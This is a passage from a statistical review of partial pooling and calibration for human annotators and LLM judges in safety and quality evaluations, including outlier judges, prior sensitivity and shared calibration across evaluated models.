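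One surviving interaction was probably an accident of sampling. Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters, but they had happened to receive more of these comments, which they tended to rate as not hateful. A partially pooled model could produce the same kind of spurious interaction if it had too little information about the comments.

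Maurer and colleagues also tested whether their findings would recur with new people. They randomly divided the 4,309 annotators of a third dataset, D3CODE, into two halves with similar demographics and fitted the same model to each. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The others may still be real, because a modest effect can easily fall just short of the threshold in one half. But the result is a reason for caution about interactions that Homan and colleagues estimated from ten people.

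The only annotator characteristic that survived by itself in both halves was a moral attitude, the importance annotators placed on protecting others from harm. In the fourth dataset, the characteristics that survived most consistently were annotators' opinions on whether they would be fine seeing a particular comment and whether it should be removed. These opinions are so close to the toxicity rating that their predictive value is unsurprising.

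### Finding groups from the raters' answers

If raters' demographics predict their opinions poorly, an analyst can try to infer groups from their labels instead. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) asked ten annotators to label the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The least strict annotator flagged 379 comments and the strictest flagged 1,575, although all ten had similar demographic backgrounds.

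In their model, the probability that annotator j flags comment i is

P(flag) = Φ(λ_j × θ_i,g − γ_j)

Each annotator j belongs to one group g, and θ_i,g is the severity of comment i as that group sees it. The threshold γ_j measures how reluctant the annotator is to flag anything, and λ_j measures how strongly the annotator responds to severity. The model infers the number of groups and their membership from the data using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new groups to form when the existing ones fit poorly.

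The model divided the annotators into groups of six and four, and the two groups' severity scores had a correlation of 0.60. Each group included both strict and lenient annotators, so the groups differed in which comments they considered worse. A single strictness effect per rater can't represent this difference. Both groups agreed that comments with offensive language and stereotypes were racist, but they disagreed more often about political commentary.

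Partial pooling could then shrink each annotator toward others with similar judgments, whatever their demographics. But ten annotators are too few to show how many such groups exist in a wider population. Cucco and colleagues also compared versions of their model with correlated and uncorrelated severity scores, but did not report the fit of a model with only one severity score per comment.

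## Tests of whether pooling improves estimates

In theory, partial pooling lowers total error if the population model is roughly right. Researchers can test this by fitting pooled and unpooled models to the same labels and seeing which does better. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models, covering complete, partial and no pooling, on four datasets. The raters were people working on language tasks unrelated to safety, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

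### Six models of human raters

All six models infer each item's true label. They differ in how they treat raters and items:

| Model | Assumption | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | All raters share the same error rates | Complete |
| Dawid-Skene | Each rater has separate error rates | None |
| MACE | A rater either gives the true label or picks one by habit | None |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | Raters' error rates come from a population | Partial, across raters |
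| Item difficulty | Raters are alike but items differ | Partial, across items |
| Logistic random effects | Both raters and items differ | Partial, across both |

Three of the datasets came from paid online workers and had ten labels per item. The workers chose the meaning of an ambiguous word (WSD, 34 raters), decided whether one sentence implies another (RTE, 164 raters), or put two events in order (TEMP, 76 raters). In the fourth dataset, PD, 294 players of an online game sorted 5,892 phrases into four categories, such as those that introduce something new and those that refer back to something. The median rater gave only 13 to 20 labels, depending on the dataset, which ought to favour pooling.

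Paun and colleagues compared the models on four criteria:

- how often the inferred labels matched reference labels
- how well the model predicted labels that it had not seen
- how closely raters' estimated accuracy correlated with their accuracy against the reference labels
- whether accuracy rose after removing the items whose labels were least certain

The table shows the first two criteria. The prediction score is the log probability of the unseen labels per item, so values closer to zero are better. PD had too few labels per item to fit the two models with item effects.

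| Model | Accuracy, RTE | Accuracy, PD | Prediction, WSD | Prediction, RTE | Prediction, TEMP | Prediction, PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.75 | −5.93 | −5.84 | −4.67 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 | −1.19 | −4.98 | −2.61 | −2.99 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.70 | −4.86 | −2.65 | −3.52 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.63 | −4.71 | −2.62 | −3.02 |
| Item difficulty | 0.89 | – | −0.75 | −5.97 | −5.84 | – |
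| Logistic random effects | 0.93 | – | −0.59 | −4.79 | −2.63 | – |

Partial pooling did little to improve the accuracy of the inferred labels. Every model was about 99 percent accurate on WSD and 94 percent accurate on TEMP. On RTE, hierarchical Dawid-Skene was one point more accurate than the unpooled version, but the difference was not statistically significant. On PD it was five points less accurate, or about 300 more wrong labels. Paun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on PD to the mix of players. A handful of skilled players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest, so the raters formed two groups instead of one. They suggest a population prior with more than one peak but report no test of it.

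Pooling helped more with predicting unseen labels. Hierarchical Dawid-Skene beat the unpooled version on WSD and RTE, tied with it on TEMP and did very slightly worse on PD. On WSD, the pooled model gave a typical unseen label about 6 percent more probability than the unpooled model did.

Part of that improvement came from the unpooled model's poor prior. The model used a flat prior over WSD's three possible labels, so if a rater had seen no items from a category, their estimated accuracy on that category was one third. Two correct labels would raise the estimate to only 60 percent, but the WSD raters were all more than 95 percent accurate. MACE also doesn't pool raters, but it has fewer parameters for each one, and it came close to the hierarchical model on WSD. A fixed prior favoring accurate raters might therefore have achieved much of the same improvement.

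The prediction test also left out the cases where pooling should help most. Paun and colleagues divided each rater's labels into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, so the test included no new raters. On PD, they also excluded players with fewer than five labels.

On the third criterion, the pooled and unpooled versions of Dawid-Skene had nearly equal correlations on WSD, RTE and TEMP. On PD, the correlation was 0.76 with partial pooling and 0.88 without it. Paun and colleagues calculated each rater's accuracy as the share of their labels that matched the model's inferred labels, so this criterion doesn't test the shrunken estimates. A rater with two labels could score only 0, 50 or 100 percent, however much the model had shrunk that rater's error rates.

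On the fourth criterion, removing uncertain items made every model more accurate, whether or not it pooled.

### Shrinking the weights of LLM judges

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tests a form of partial pooling on LLM judges. The model is a version of the ordered-logistic model from the third section. It gives each item a latent quality θ and predicts judge j's score for item i with

P(score ≥ k) = logit⁻¹(α_j × θ_i − β_jk)

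Each judge j has its own cutpoints, β_jk, and a discrimination, α_j, which measures how strongly its scores depend on quality. A judge's influence on the combined score is roughly proportional to α_j². The discriminations have a horseshoe prior, like the one Maurer and colleagues used for demographic effects. This prior pulls a weak judge's discrimination toward zero rather than toward the panel's mean. The whole panel's scores help determine how strong the pull is, so each judge's estimate depends partly on the others' scores.

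Five LLM judges rated news summaries (SummEval) and dialogue responses (Topical-Chat). Two of Ahn's experiments together allow a comparison of all three kinds of pooling. The figures are rank correlations between the combined scores and human ratings:

| Treatment of the judges' discriminations | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| One value for all judges | 0.533 | 0.672 |
| Separate values, no shrinkage | 0.551 | 0.697 |
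| Separate values, with shrinkage | 0.554 | 0.705 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the judges differ. Shrinkage adds only 0.003 to the correlation on SummEval and 0.008 on Topical-Chat. The comparison with no shrinkage uses the full datasets of 1,600 summaries and 360 responses, where each judge has plenty of data and a prior should matter least. Shrinkage helped more after Ahn added two adversarial judges, which reversed existing judges' scores around the middle of the scale, raising the correlation by 0.008 on SummEval and 0.017 on Topical-Chat.

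AGORA also did well on small datasets. With random subsets of 50 items, its average correlation on SummEval was 0.550, compared with 0.529 for unpooled Dawid-Skene and 0.526 for a simple average of the judges' scores. Partial pooling could explain the advantage over Dawid-Skene, but so could other differences between the models. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene has 25 error probabilities per judge and ignores the order of the scores, whereas AGORA has five parameters per judge and uses the order. With 50 items, 86 percent of the cells in the Dawid-Skene error tables contained fewer than five observations. Ahn did not compare AGORA with a hierarchical Dawid-Skene model, which would have been a more informative baseline.

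In a panel of 14 judges, those with higher estimated weights also tended to agree more with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.65 on SummEval, 0.82 on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on a set of translations. AGORA gives only a point estimate of each judge's weight, with no credible interval, and the ratings concern quality rather than safety.

### Calibrating every judge or selecting the best

A developer with a few reference labels can use them to find the most accurate judges and drop the rest, or can keep the whole panel and use the labels to learn how much weight to give each judge's vote. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared these options on four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two answers.

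Li's basic model counts how many of n labelled pairs a judge got right, c, and gives that judge's vote a weight of

log((c + 1) / (n − c + 1))

A judge that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its votes count toward the opposite label. AGORA allows only positive discriminations, so it can at best reduce such a judge's weight to near zero.

Each judge has its own fixed, flat prior in this formula, so Li's experiments don't test partial pooling. Partial pooling can matter when labels are scarce. With the flat prior, a judge who is right on three of five pairs gets a weight of log(4 / 3), or 0.29. If the population estimated from the panel had a mean accuracy of 80 percent and counted as much as 20 pairs, the same judge would get a weight of log(19 / 6), or 1.15, because pooling would pull the judge's estimated accuracy most of the way to that mean.

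After combining the votes, Li adjusts the resulting probability with a calibration curve fitted to the labelled pairs. The main measure is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges had a lower log loss than the full panel of 38 before calibration (0.589 compared with 1.224), but a higher one afterwards (0.019 compared with 0.016). Li found the same reversal on the other three benchmarks, though on one the ten most accurate judges did about as well as the full panel. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a loss of 0.01, while the top five needed more than 300.

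The calibrated losses are hard to reconcile with the judges' accuracy. A prediction on the wrong side of 50 percent adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average loss of 0.016 means at most 2.3 percent of the predictions were wrong. Yet the uncalibrated panel was wrong on 26 percent of the JudgeBench pairs. A calibration curve only adjusts the panel's probabilities, which would not normally remove nearly all of its errors. It could do so if the data gave the better answer the same label in almost every pair, because the curve could then learn the label instead of the judges' reliability. Without another explanation, the result is weak evidence for keeping every judge.

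### A hierarchical model without a test of pooling

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposes a model that does pool. It predicts the human score y from the LLM judge's score x, with a separate line for each rubric (a set of scoring instructions):

y ~ Normal(α_r + β_r × x, σ_r²)

The intercepts α_r and slopes β_r come from distributions shared across rubrics, so the estimates for a new rubric with only five human scores could use information from the other rubrics.

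The experiments use a single rubric with fixed priors, which Morandi lists as a limitation. They also use no real LLM judge. A formula generated the judge's scores from GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 answers, and those same ratings served as the reference in place of human scores. When Morandi repeated the experiment 50 times, he used ordinary least squares instead of the Bayesian model because their estimates agreed to within 0.001. The prior therefore made almost no difference with 100 or more reference scores.

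What the experiments do compare is a straight line with a flexible neural network. The line's mean absolute error was 0.356 points with 100 reference scores and 0.359 with 1,500, while the network's error fell from 0.340 to 0.320. (The list of contributions credits the line with the lower error at 100 scores, but the results table gives that advantage to the network.)

A test of pooling would need several rubrics, including some with very few reference scores. With as much noise as in Morandi's data, five scores would give a rubric's slope a standard error of about 0.20. If the true slopes had a known mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 across rubrics, partial pooling would reduce the typical error to about 0.09. With 100 scores, it would reduce the error only from 0.044 to 0.041.

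### Pooling across prompts and tasks

Other recent tests pool benchmark questions instead of judges. Llewellyn and colleagues pooled across clusters of prompts on adversarial-robustness benchmarks and reported that this reduced mean absolute error by 4 to 73 percent. *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) pools across groups of programming tasks to estimate an AI agent's score on a full benchmark after running only 10 percent of the tasks.

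HSPR puts two tasks in the same group if every earlier agent either solved both or failed both. A new agent's success rate in each group has a Beta prior centred on the rate expected from its general ability. Solving one task raises the agent's estimated success rate on the rest of the group, but not to 100%.

The method also uses the groups to decide which task to run next. For a given level of general ability, the covariance between one task's result and the full score is

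(m × (1 − m) + (U − 1) × v) / N

where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, U is the number of untested tasks in the group, m is the expected success rate, and v is the variance of that rate. The first term reflects what the agent's result adds to the score directly. The second reflects what it reveals about the rest of the group, and it is zero when only one task remains.

On the benchmark SWE-bench Full, for example, about 950 of the 2,294 tasks had not been solved by any earlier agent. If the expected success rate on those tasks is 2 percent, the second term is about 18 times the first under Chen and colleagues' settings. Testing the agent on a few of these tasks is therefore worthwhile, even though it will probably fail each one.

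Removing the group uncertainty raised the average error across four benchmarks from 1.664 to 1.808 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the difference, from −0.012 to 0.302, includes zero. The results for the individual benchmarks explain why the average is uncertain:

| Benchmark | Average tasks per group | Error with group uncertainty | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 1.5 | 1.927 | 1.895 |
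| Verified | 1.2 | 1.915 | 1.970 |
| Pro | 3.3 | 2.098 | 2.034 |
| Full | 8.3 | 0.717 | 1.331 |

The average improvement comes entirely from Full, which had only 14 agents. The hierarchy made results slightly worse on Lite and Pro. The improvement on Full is plausible because its groups are large, but one benchmark can't establish that group size was the cause.

Much of the improvement on Full came from choosing different tasks. With group uncertainty, HSPR used 13 percent of its runs on tasks that no earlier agent had solved, compared with 0.2 percent without it. When Chen and colleagues kept the choice of tasks the same, the hierarchy reduced the error only from 0.902 to 0.722. A developer could use a similar method to choose which items to send to human raters, but one with a fixed set of labels should expect the smaller kind of gain.

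### Frequentist alternatives

An analyst can account for judges' errors and dependent verdicts without a Bayesian model. The toolkit evalstats, from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, takes a frequentist approach for mostly practical reasons. It keeps the significance tests that researchers already know, and it selects methods automatically according to how they performed in simulations. In simulations of paired yes-or-no data, a non-Bayesian interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. According to the paper, mixed models are also hard to fit to small evaluation datasets. The toolkit still uses a Bayesian interval for some rating data. The simulations are not evidence against partial pooling, because the method of Bowyer and colleagues compares two systems on the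 same items and doesn't pool judges.

Evalstats uses prediction-powered inference to correct an LLM judge's errors. Suppose a judge flags 30 percent of 1,000 outputs. Humans label a random 50 of them and find 20 percent unsafe, while the judge flags 32 percent of the same 50. The judge's flag rate is 12 points too high in this sample, so the basic correction lowers the overall estimate from 30 to 18 percent. The full method gives the judge's scores less weight if they correlate poorly with human scores. It needs a random sample of human labels but no model of how the judge makes mistakes.

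The benefit depends on the squared correlation between human and judge scores, ρ². If humans have labelled n of N items, the correction gives about the same precision as

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

human labels. With 50 labels among 1,000 items, this is 81 labels if ρ² is 0.4, and 208 if it is 0.8.

A judge that agrees closely with humans can still need the correction. In one simulated example, a judge that favoured long answers compared two versions of a chatbot's feedback on a 25-point scale. Its agreement with human scores was 0.83, but it rated the shorter version 0.08 points lower. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the shorter version was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true difference in the simulation was 1.5 points.

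The toolkit reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and it recommends at least 30 for each condition. A developer with 40 harm categories would need 1,200 labels to follow that recommendation. A hierarchical model could give estimates from fewer labels, but the estimates would depend on the assumption that the categories resemble one another.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommended for language-model evaluations in 2024, account for dependence between verdicts. The method adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them, so verdicts that vary together widen the standard error. In the third section's example of ten judges who each label the same 50 items, treating the verdicts as independent gave a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Clustering by item gives about 3.7, and clustering by both item and judge gives about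 4.2, the correct value. But with only ten judges, the estimate of how much the judges contribute to the standard error is noisy. The method adjusts only the uncertainty in the overall average, so it doesn't improve the estimate for a judge with few labels.

Ordinary mixed models also pool, so they improve such estimates too. Standard software estimates tau by a form of maximum likelihood and then applies empirical Bayes. Whether to pool is therefore a separate choice from whether to use Bayesian or frequentist methods.

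With few judges, a standard mixed model often estimates tau as exactly zero, the problem described in the second section. Suppose five judges each label 100 items, with an average flag rate of 20 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between their true rates. The estimate would be zero in about 37 percent of such panels, compared with about 12 percent if there were 20 judges.

### Where the measured gains were largest

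In the study by Paun and colleagues, the advantage of partial pooling over each alternative varied widely between datasets. The table gives the improvement in the prediction score per item for hierarchical Dawid-Skene:

| Dataset | Median labels per rater | Improvement over no pooling | Improvement over complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD | 20 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| RTE | 20 | 0.27 | 1.22 |
| PD | 13 | −0.03 | 1.65 |
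| TEMP | 16 | −0.01 | 3.22 |

Partial pooling improved most on no pooling on WSD, where the raters were so alike that complete pooling did nearly as well. On TEMP, the raters differed so much that complete pooling did badly, and partial pooling did no better than separate estimates. The median TEMP rater had even fewer labels than the median WSD rater, so having few labels per rater was not enough to make pooling useful. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches the theory, in which a large tau leaves each estimate close to the judge's own data.

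Ahn found that AGORA improved most on a simple average when the LLM judges in a panel varied in quality. Ahn measured this unevenness by calculating each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, the rank correlation between unevenness and AGORA's advantage was 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random scores, the simple average's correlation with human ratings on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. In the full panel of 14 judges, whose quality was more even, AGORA was only 0.005 ahead of the simple average.

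A developer can calculate this measure before collecting any human labels. But a high value means only that some judges agree with the panel less than others do, and the judge who disagrees most may be the only one who is right.

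## When pooling leads to wrong conclusions

Partial pooling can make a faulty judge look typical. When the panel is small, the results can also depend more on the prior than on the judges' verdicts. The sampler's diagnostics don't detect either problem.

### A judge that does not belong

Suppose a panel's sensitivities follow a Beta(32, 8) distribution, which has a mean of 0.80 and carries as much weight as 40 reference items. One LLM judge has a software bug that turns most of its flags into passes, and it catches only 1 of 10 unsafe reference items. The model estimates the judge's sensitivity as (32 + 1) / (40 + 10) = 0.66. The 95 percent equal-tailed interval runs from 0.52 to 0.78, far above the judge's raw rate of 0.10.

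The analyst can detect the problem from the raw count. A judge from the Beta(32, 8) population would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of catching at most 1 of 10 unsafe items, so chance is an unlikely explanation even in a panel of 100 judges. For this check, the analyst should estimate the population from the other judges. Using the suspect judge's own pooled posterior instead raises the probability to about 1 in 860, because that posterior already includes the unusual result.

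A broken judge can also distort the estimates for the other judges. Suppose nine judges have sensitivities around 0.80, with a tau of 0.4 on the logit scale, and a tenth has a sensitivity of 0.10. Including the tenth judge raises tau to about 1.2. For one of the nine judges with 10 unsafe items, this raises the weight on that judge's own data from about 20 to 70 percent and removes most of the benefit of pooling. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) similarly warns that, in estimates for small geographic areas, the standard normal model fails when some areas are substantial outliers.

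One remedy is to use a population distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme judges rare instead of nearly impossible. With a normal distribution on the logit scale and a tau of 0.4, the broken judge's estimate is 0.63. A Student-t distribution with the same scale and four degrees of freedom lowers it to 0.30.

Another remedy is a mixture, which allows for the possibility that a judge comes from outside the main population:

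sensitivity ~ 0.95 × Beta(32, 8) + 0.05 × Beta(1, 1)

The second part is a flat distribution, so a judge from outside the population could have any sensitivity. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each judge is an outsider:

| Unsafe items caught | Estimate from Beta(32, 8) | Estimate from the mixture | Probability of being an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 12% |
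| 1 of 10 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 99% |

The mixture hardly changes the estimate for an ordinary judge but almost stops pooling the broken one. Medical statisticians use a similar model in basket trials, which test one drug on several groups of patients. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) describes a version called EXNEX, in which each group's log-odds of responding come either from a shared normal population or from a prior for that group alone. According to *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024), researchers must choose the probabilities of these two sources before the trial, often with little information. The choice matters little for an obvious outlier. If the outsider probability in the example were 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the broken judge's estimate would still be only 0.21.

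Hierarchical models have many variants. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) lists a mixture of two populations with different amounts of variation, as well as models with horseshoe priors. Ahn chose a horseshoe prior for LLM judges because the usual log-normal prior pulls every judge's discrimination toward one typical value, even when a judge's scores carry almost no information.

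If the analyst knows why a judge is different, a separate judge type is better than a mixture. For example, judges that use an older version of the prompt could have their own population mean. The types should be based on facts about the judges, not their verdicts, because grouping judges by flag rate guarantees a difference between the groups. Before changing the model, someone should read a few of the suspect judge's answers to check for a software bug. If there is one, the judge may belong in the population again once the bug is fixed.

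### Too few judges to estimate tau

Suppose three LLM judges each label about 70 comparable items and flag 12, 20 and 31 percent of them. On the logit scale, neighbouring rates are 0.6 apart, and each has a sampling standard deviation of about 0.3. The best-fitting value of tau, the standard deviation of the judges' underlying rates on that scale, is about 0.5. But the observed rates are about a fifth as probable with a tau of 0 or 2 as with a tau of 0.5, so the data rule out neither value.

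The prior therefore has a large effect. The table compares a uniform prior with two half-normal priors, each the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero:

| Prior on tau | Posterior median of tau | Probability that tau exceeds 2 | Average weight on a judge's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.3 | 0.32 | Almost 0 | 48% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.62 | 1% | 73% |
| Uniform | 1.1 | 30% | 85% |

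If tau were 2 and a typical judge flagged 20 percent of items, other judges would commonly flag anywhere from 0.5 to 93 percent. Few analysts would find that range plausible, but the uniform prior gives values of tau above 2 a 30 percent probability. With 30 judges and the same observed spread, all three medians would be close to 0.5.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) explains why small panels cause this problem. With one or two groups, a uniform prior on tau leads to an infinite tau and no pooling at all. With three groups, the posterior is valid but has a long right tail. In the eight-schools study of how coaching affects test scores, the uniform prior worked well for all eight schools but gave unreasonably high values of tau when Gelman used only the first three. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero and declines gradually, removed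 most of the implausible tail.

Gelman also advises against an older default, the inverse-gamma prior on tau². Analysts set its parameter ε to a tiny number such as 0.001 to make the prior uninformative. However, the prior peaks sharply near zero, and the data can never rule out a tau of exactly zero. When small values of tau are plausible, the amount of pooling therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of ε.

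In 2006 Gelman recommended starting with a uniform prior, and using a half-Cauchy or related prior for fewer than about five groups. By 2018 he favoured a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, according to his blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018). *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), which deals with combining medical studies, finds no consensus on how to choose such priors and no clear threshold for "few" studies. It also argues that analysts don't need to find the threshold, because an informative prior does no harm when there are many studies.

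Even a prior scale of 1 can be too weak. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalysed the Santa Clara County Covid-19 survey described in the first section, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. Thirteen earlier studies had measured the antibody test's specificity, but only three had measured its sensitivity. The survey had no reference labels, so the model had to use the earlier studies to predict the test's error rates in the survey.

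With half-normal priors of scale 1 on the variation between studies, the 95 percent interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 16 percent. The upper end seems implausibly high, given that only 1.5 percent of people tested positive. It was that high because three studies were too few to rule out very large variation between them, so the interval for the test's sensitivity in Santa Clara extended down to 6.5 percent. At that sensitivity, if prevalence were 16 percent, only about 1 percent of the people tested would be true positives.

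Gelman and Carpenter then reduced the scale to 0.3, which narrowed the prevalence interval to between 0.1 and 2.1 percent. The median was 1.6 percent under both priors. They argue that the first result was useful because its implausibility made them realise they had left knowledge about the test out of the model. The argument is reasonable, but 0.3 is a fairly strong assumption. *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists the counts for the three studies, which detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known positives. If the true sensitivity were the same in all three, chance would produce differences this large only about once in 200 times.

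A developer who has measured an LLM judge's sensitivity on three datasets and then uses the judge on a fourth has the same problem. Choosing the prior after seeing the results also makes it easy to pick a prior that gives a reassuringly low unsafe rate.

### Reporting how much the prior matters

The best protection is to publish the results under several priors. Gelman and Carpenter refitted their model with a grid of prior scales for sensitivity and specificity. The median prevalence hardly changed, but its interval became very wide when the scale for sensitivity exceeded 0.5. The scale for specificity mattered less because 13 studies had measured specificity. Very small scales produced narrow intervals only by forcing the error rates to be nearly identical across studies.

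For a panel of judges, a report could give the main conclusion under half-normal priors with scales of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the logit scale, and explain which prior the analyst considers most realistic. If the same judge is the strictest under all three, the choice of prior matters little for identifying the strictest judge, but it might still greatly change the prediction for a new judge.

Gelman and Vehtari also use a quicker check called power-scaling. It slightly strengthens or weakens the prior, does the same with the likelihood, and measures how much the posterior changes each time. In the Santa Clara model with the weak priors, it flagged the prevalence and the survey's sensitivity as depending heavily on the prior and hardly at all on the data. It did not flag the specificity.

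However, the prior term in their code for this check includes only the priors on the two population means. It omits the priors on the standard deviations, which caused the jump from 2.1 to 16 percent. An analyst who copies the check should add them.

A panel can also contain fewer independent judges than it seems to. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much LLM judges respond to changes in their prompts, tests 25 models from only eight vendors, one of which supplies seven of the models. The benchmark therefore calculates standard errors with the vendor as the unit and uses seven degrees of freedom for its intervals. The researchers retracted a claim in an earlier version that was based on three judges from a single vendor. In a hierarchical model, eight vendors provide only eight observations for estimating how much vendors differ, however many models each one supplies.

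### Judges who saw different items

The regression model in the third section can separate a judge's strictness from the items' tendency to be flagged only if shared items connect the judges. Suppose a developer sends one judge all the conversations about self-harm and another all the conversations about cooking. If the first judge flags more, either that judge is stricter or the conversations are worse. We can't tell which from the verdicts, because the model predicts each verdict from the sum of the judge effect and the item effect. Adding 1 to the first judge's effect and subtracting 1 from the effect of every item that judge saw leaves all the predictions unchanged.

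The model still gives an answer, because its priors divide the difference between the two effects. If a judge's verdicts are one logit above the panel's average, the share that the model attributes to the judge is approximately

tau² / (tau² + omega² / n)

where omega is the standard deviation of the item effects, n is the number of items, and the formula ignores the noise in individual verdicts. With a tau of 0.5, an omega of 2 and 100 items, the model attributes 86 percent of the difference to the judge. This is sensible if the judge received a random sample of items, since the average of 100 random items rarely differs much from the overall average. If someone chose the items, the whole difference could come from the items and the model would still blame the judge. With 1,000 items, the share rises to 98 percent, so collecting more data in the same way makes the model more confident in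 the wrong answer.

Analysts can check for this problem before fitting a model by drawing a line between every judge and each item that judge labelled, then seeing whether the diagram splits into separate pieces. If it does, judges in different pieces can't be compared without an assumption about the items. Even in a connected diagram, judges from one queue or team may all seem strict, which is a reason to ask how that group got its items. In a fitted model, the problem appears as a strong negative correlation across posterior draws between a judge's effect and the average effect of that judge's items, because the data determine only their sum.

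Random assignment solves the problem even if no two judges see the same item. When random assignment is impractical, all judges can label a common set of items in addition to their own. In the third section's example, the difference between two judges' flag rates had a standard error of 6.2 percentage points when they labelled the same 50 items. Two judges can also be compared through a third, but less precisely. If judges A and B share 50 items, and B and C share another 50, the standard error for comparing A with C is about 8.8 points.

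Adding item characteristics such as topic or source to the model helps only with differences between items that the developer has recorded. Developers who use LLM judges can usually avoid this problem by running every judge on the same items. Human raters are more expensive, so problems are more likely to arise from dividing items among them without a plan.

### One calibration for every evaluated model

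Developers often measure a judge's error rates on one AI system's outputs and use them to correct the judge's results for another system. This is complete pooling across the evaluated systems, because it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. James Fiedler tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared design, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates only from Qwen's answers, as one might if Qwen were an existing product with human labels and Gemma were a new model without any.

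The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two methods use human-labelled answers from both models, so they need twice as many labels as the shared design.

| Method | Biology (95 percent interval) | Mathematics (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
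| Shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered correction | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly more accurate, but shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate was −21.8 points, which also had the wrong sign. Both times, the corrected estimate was worse than the raw result.

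The judge's error rates explain why. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's, and it accepted 60 percent of Qwen's wrong answers and 65 percent of Gemma's. The raw verdicts therefore favoured Qwen. When both models share a calibration, the corrected difference is simply

raw difference / J

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the quantity that the fourth section called d. For Qwen's answers J was 0.38, so the correction multiplied a difference that already had the wrong sign by about 2.6.

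Fiedler recommends reporting J for each evaluated model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, the values for Mistral Large differed by 0.29, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46, a clear warning against sharing calibration. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration still gave a confident and wrong result. Failing to find a difference in J is therefore weak evidence that sharing is safe, especially when the systems are nearly tied. The check also requires human labels for both models, which takes some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

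Separate calibration removed the false confidence in biology, but its interval was too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered correction, a version of the method described in the previous section, got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval excluded the true value. No method worked well where the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

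Partial pooling offers a compromise that Fiedler did not test. The model could give a judge a separate sensitivity for each evaluated system m:

logit(sensitivity_m) = μ + c_m, with c_m ~ Normal(0, σ²)

and do the same for specificity. A system with few human labels would then borrow from the others, and a system with none would get a wide interval that reflects how much the judge's error rates vary between systems. Estimating σ requires labels from more than two or three systems, for the same reason that estimating tau requires more than two or three judges.

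### Safety judges on unfamiliar outputs

Fiedler's task was judging reasoning, but safety judges also seem to make different errors on different models' outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels of answers from four open-weight models. All the answers came from attempts to elicit harmful content. Human labellers scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

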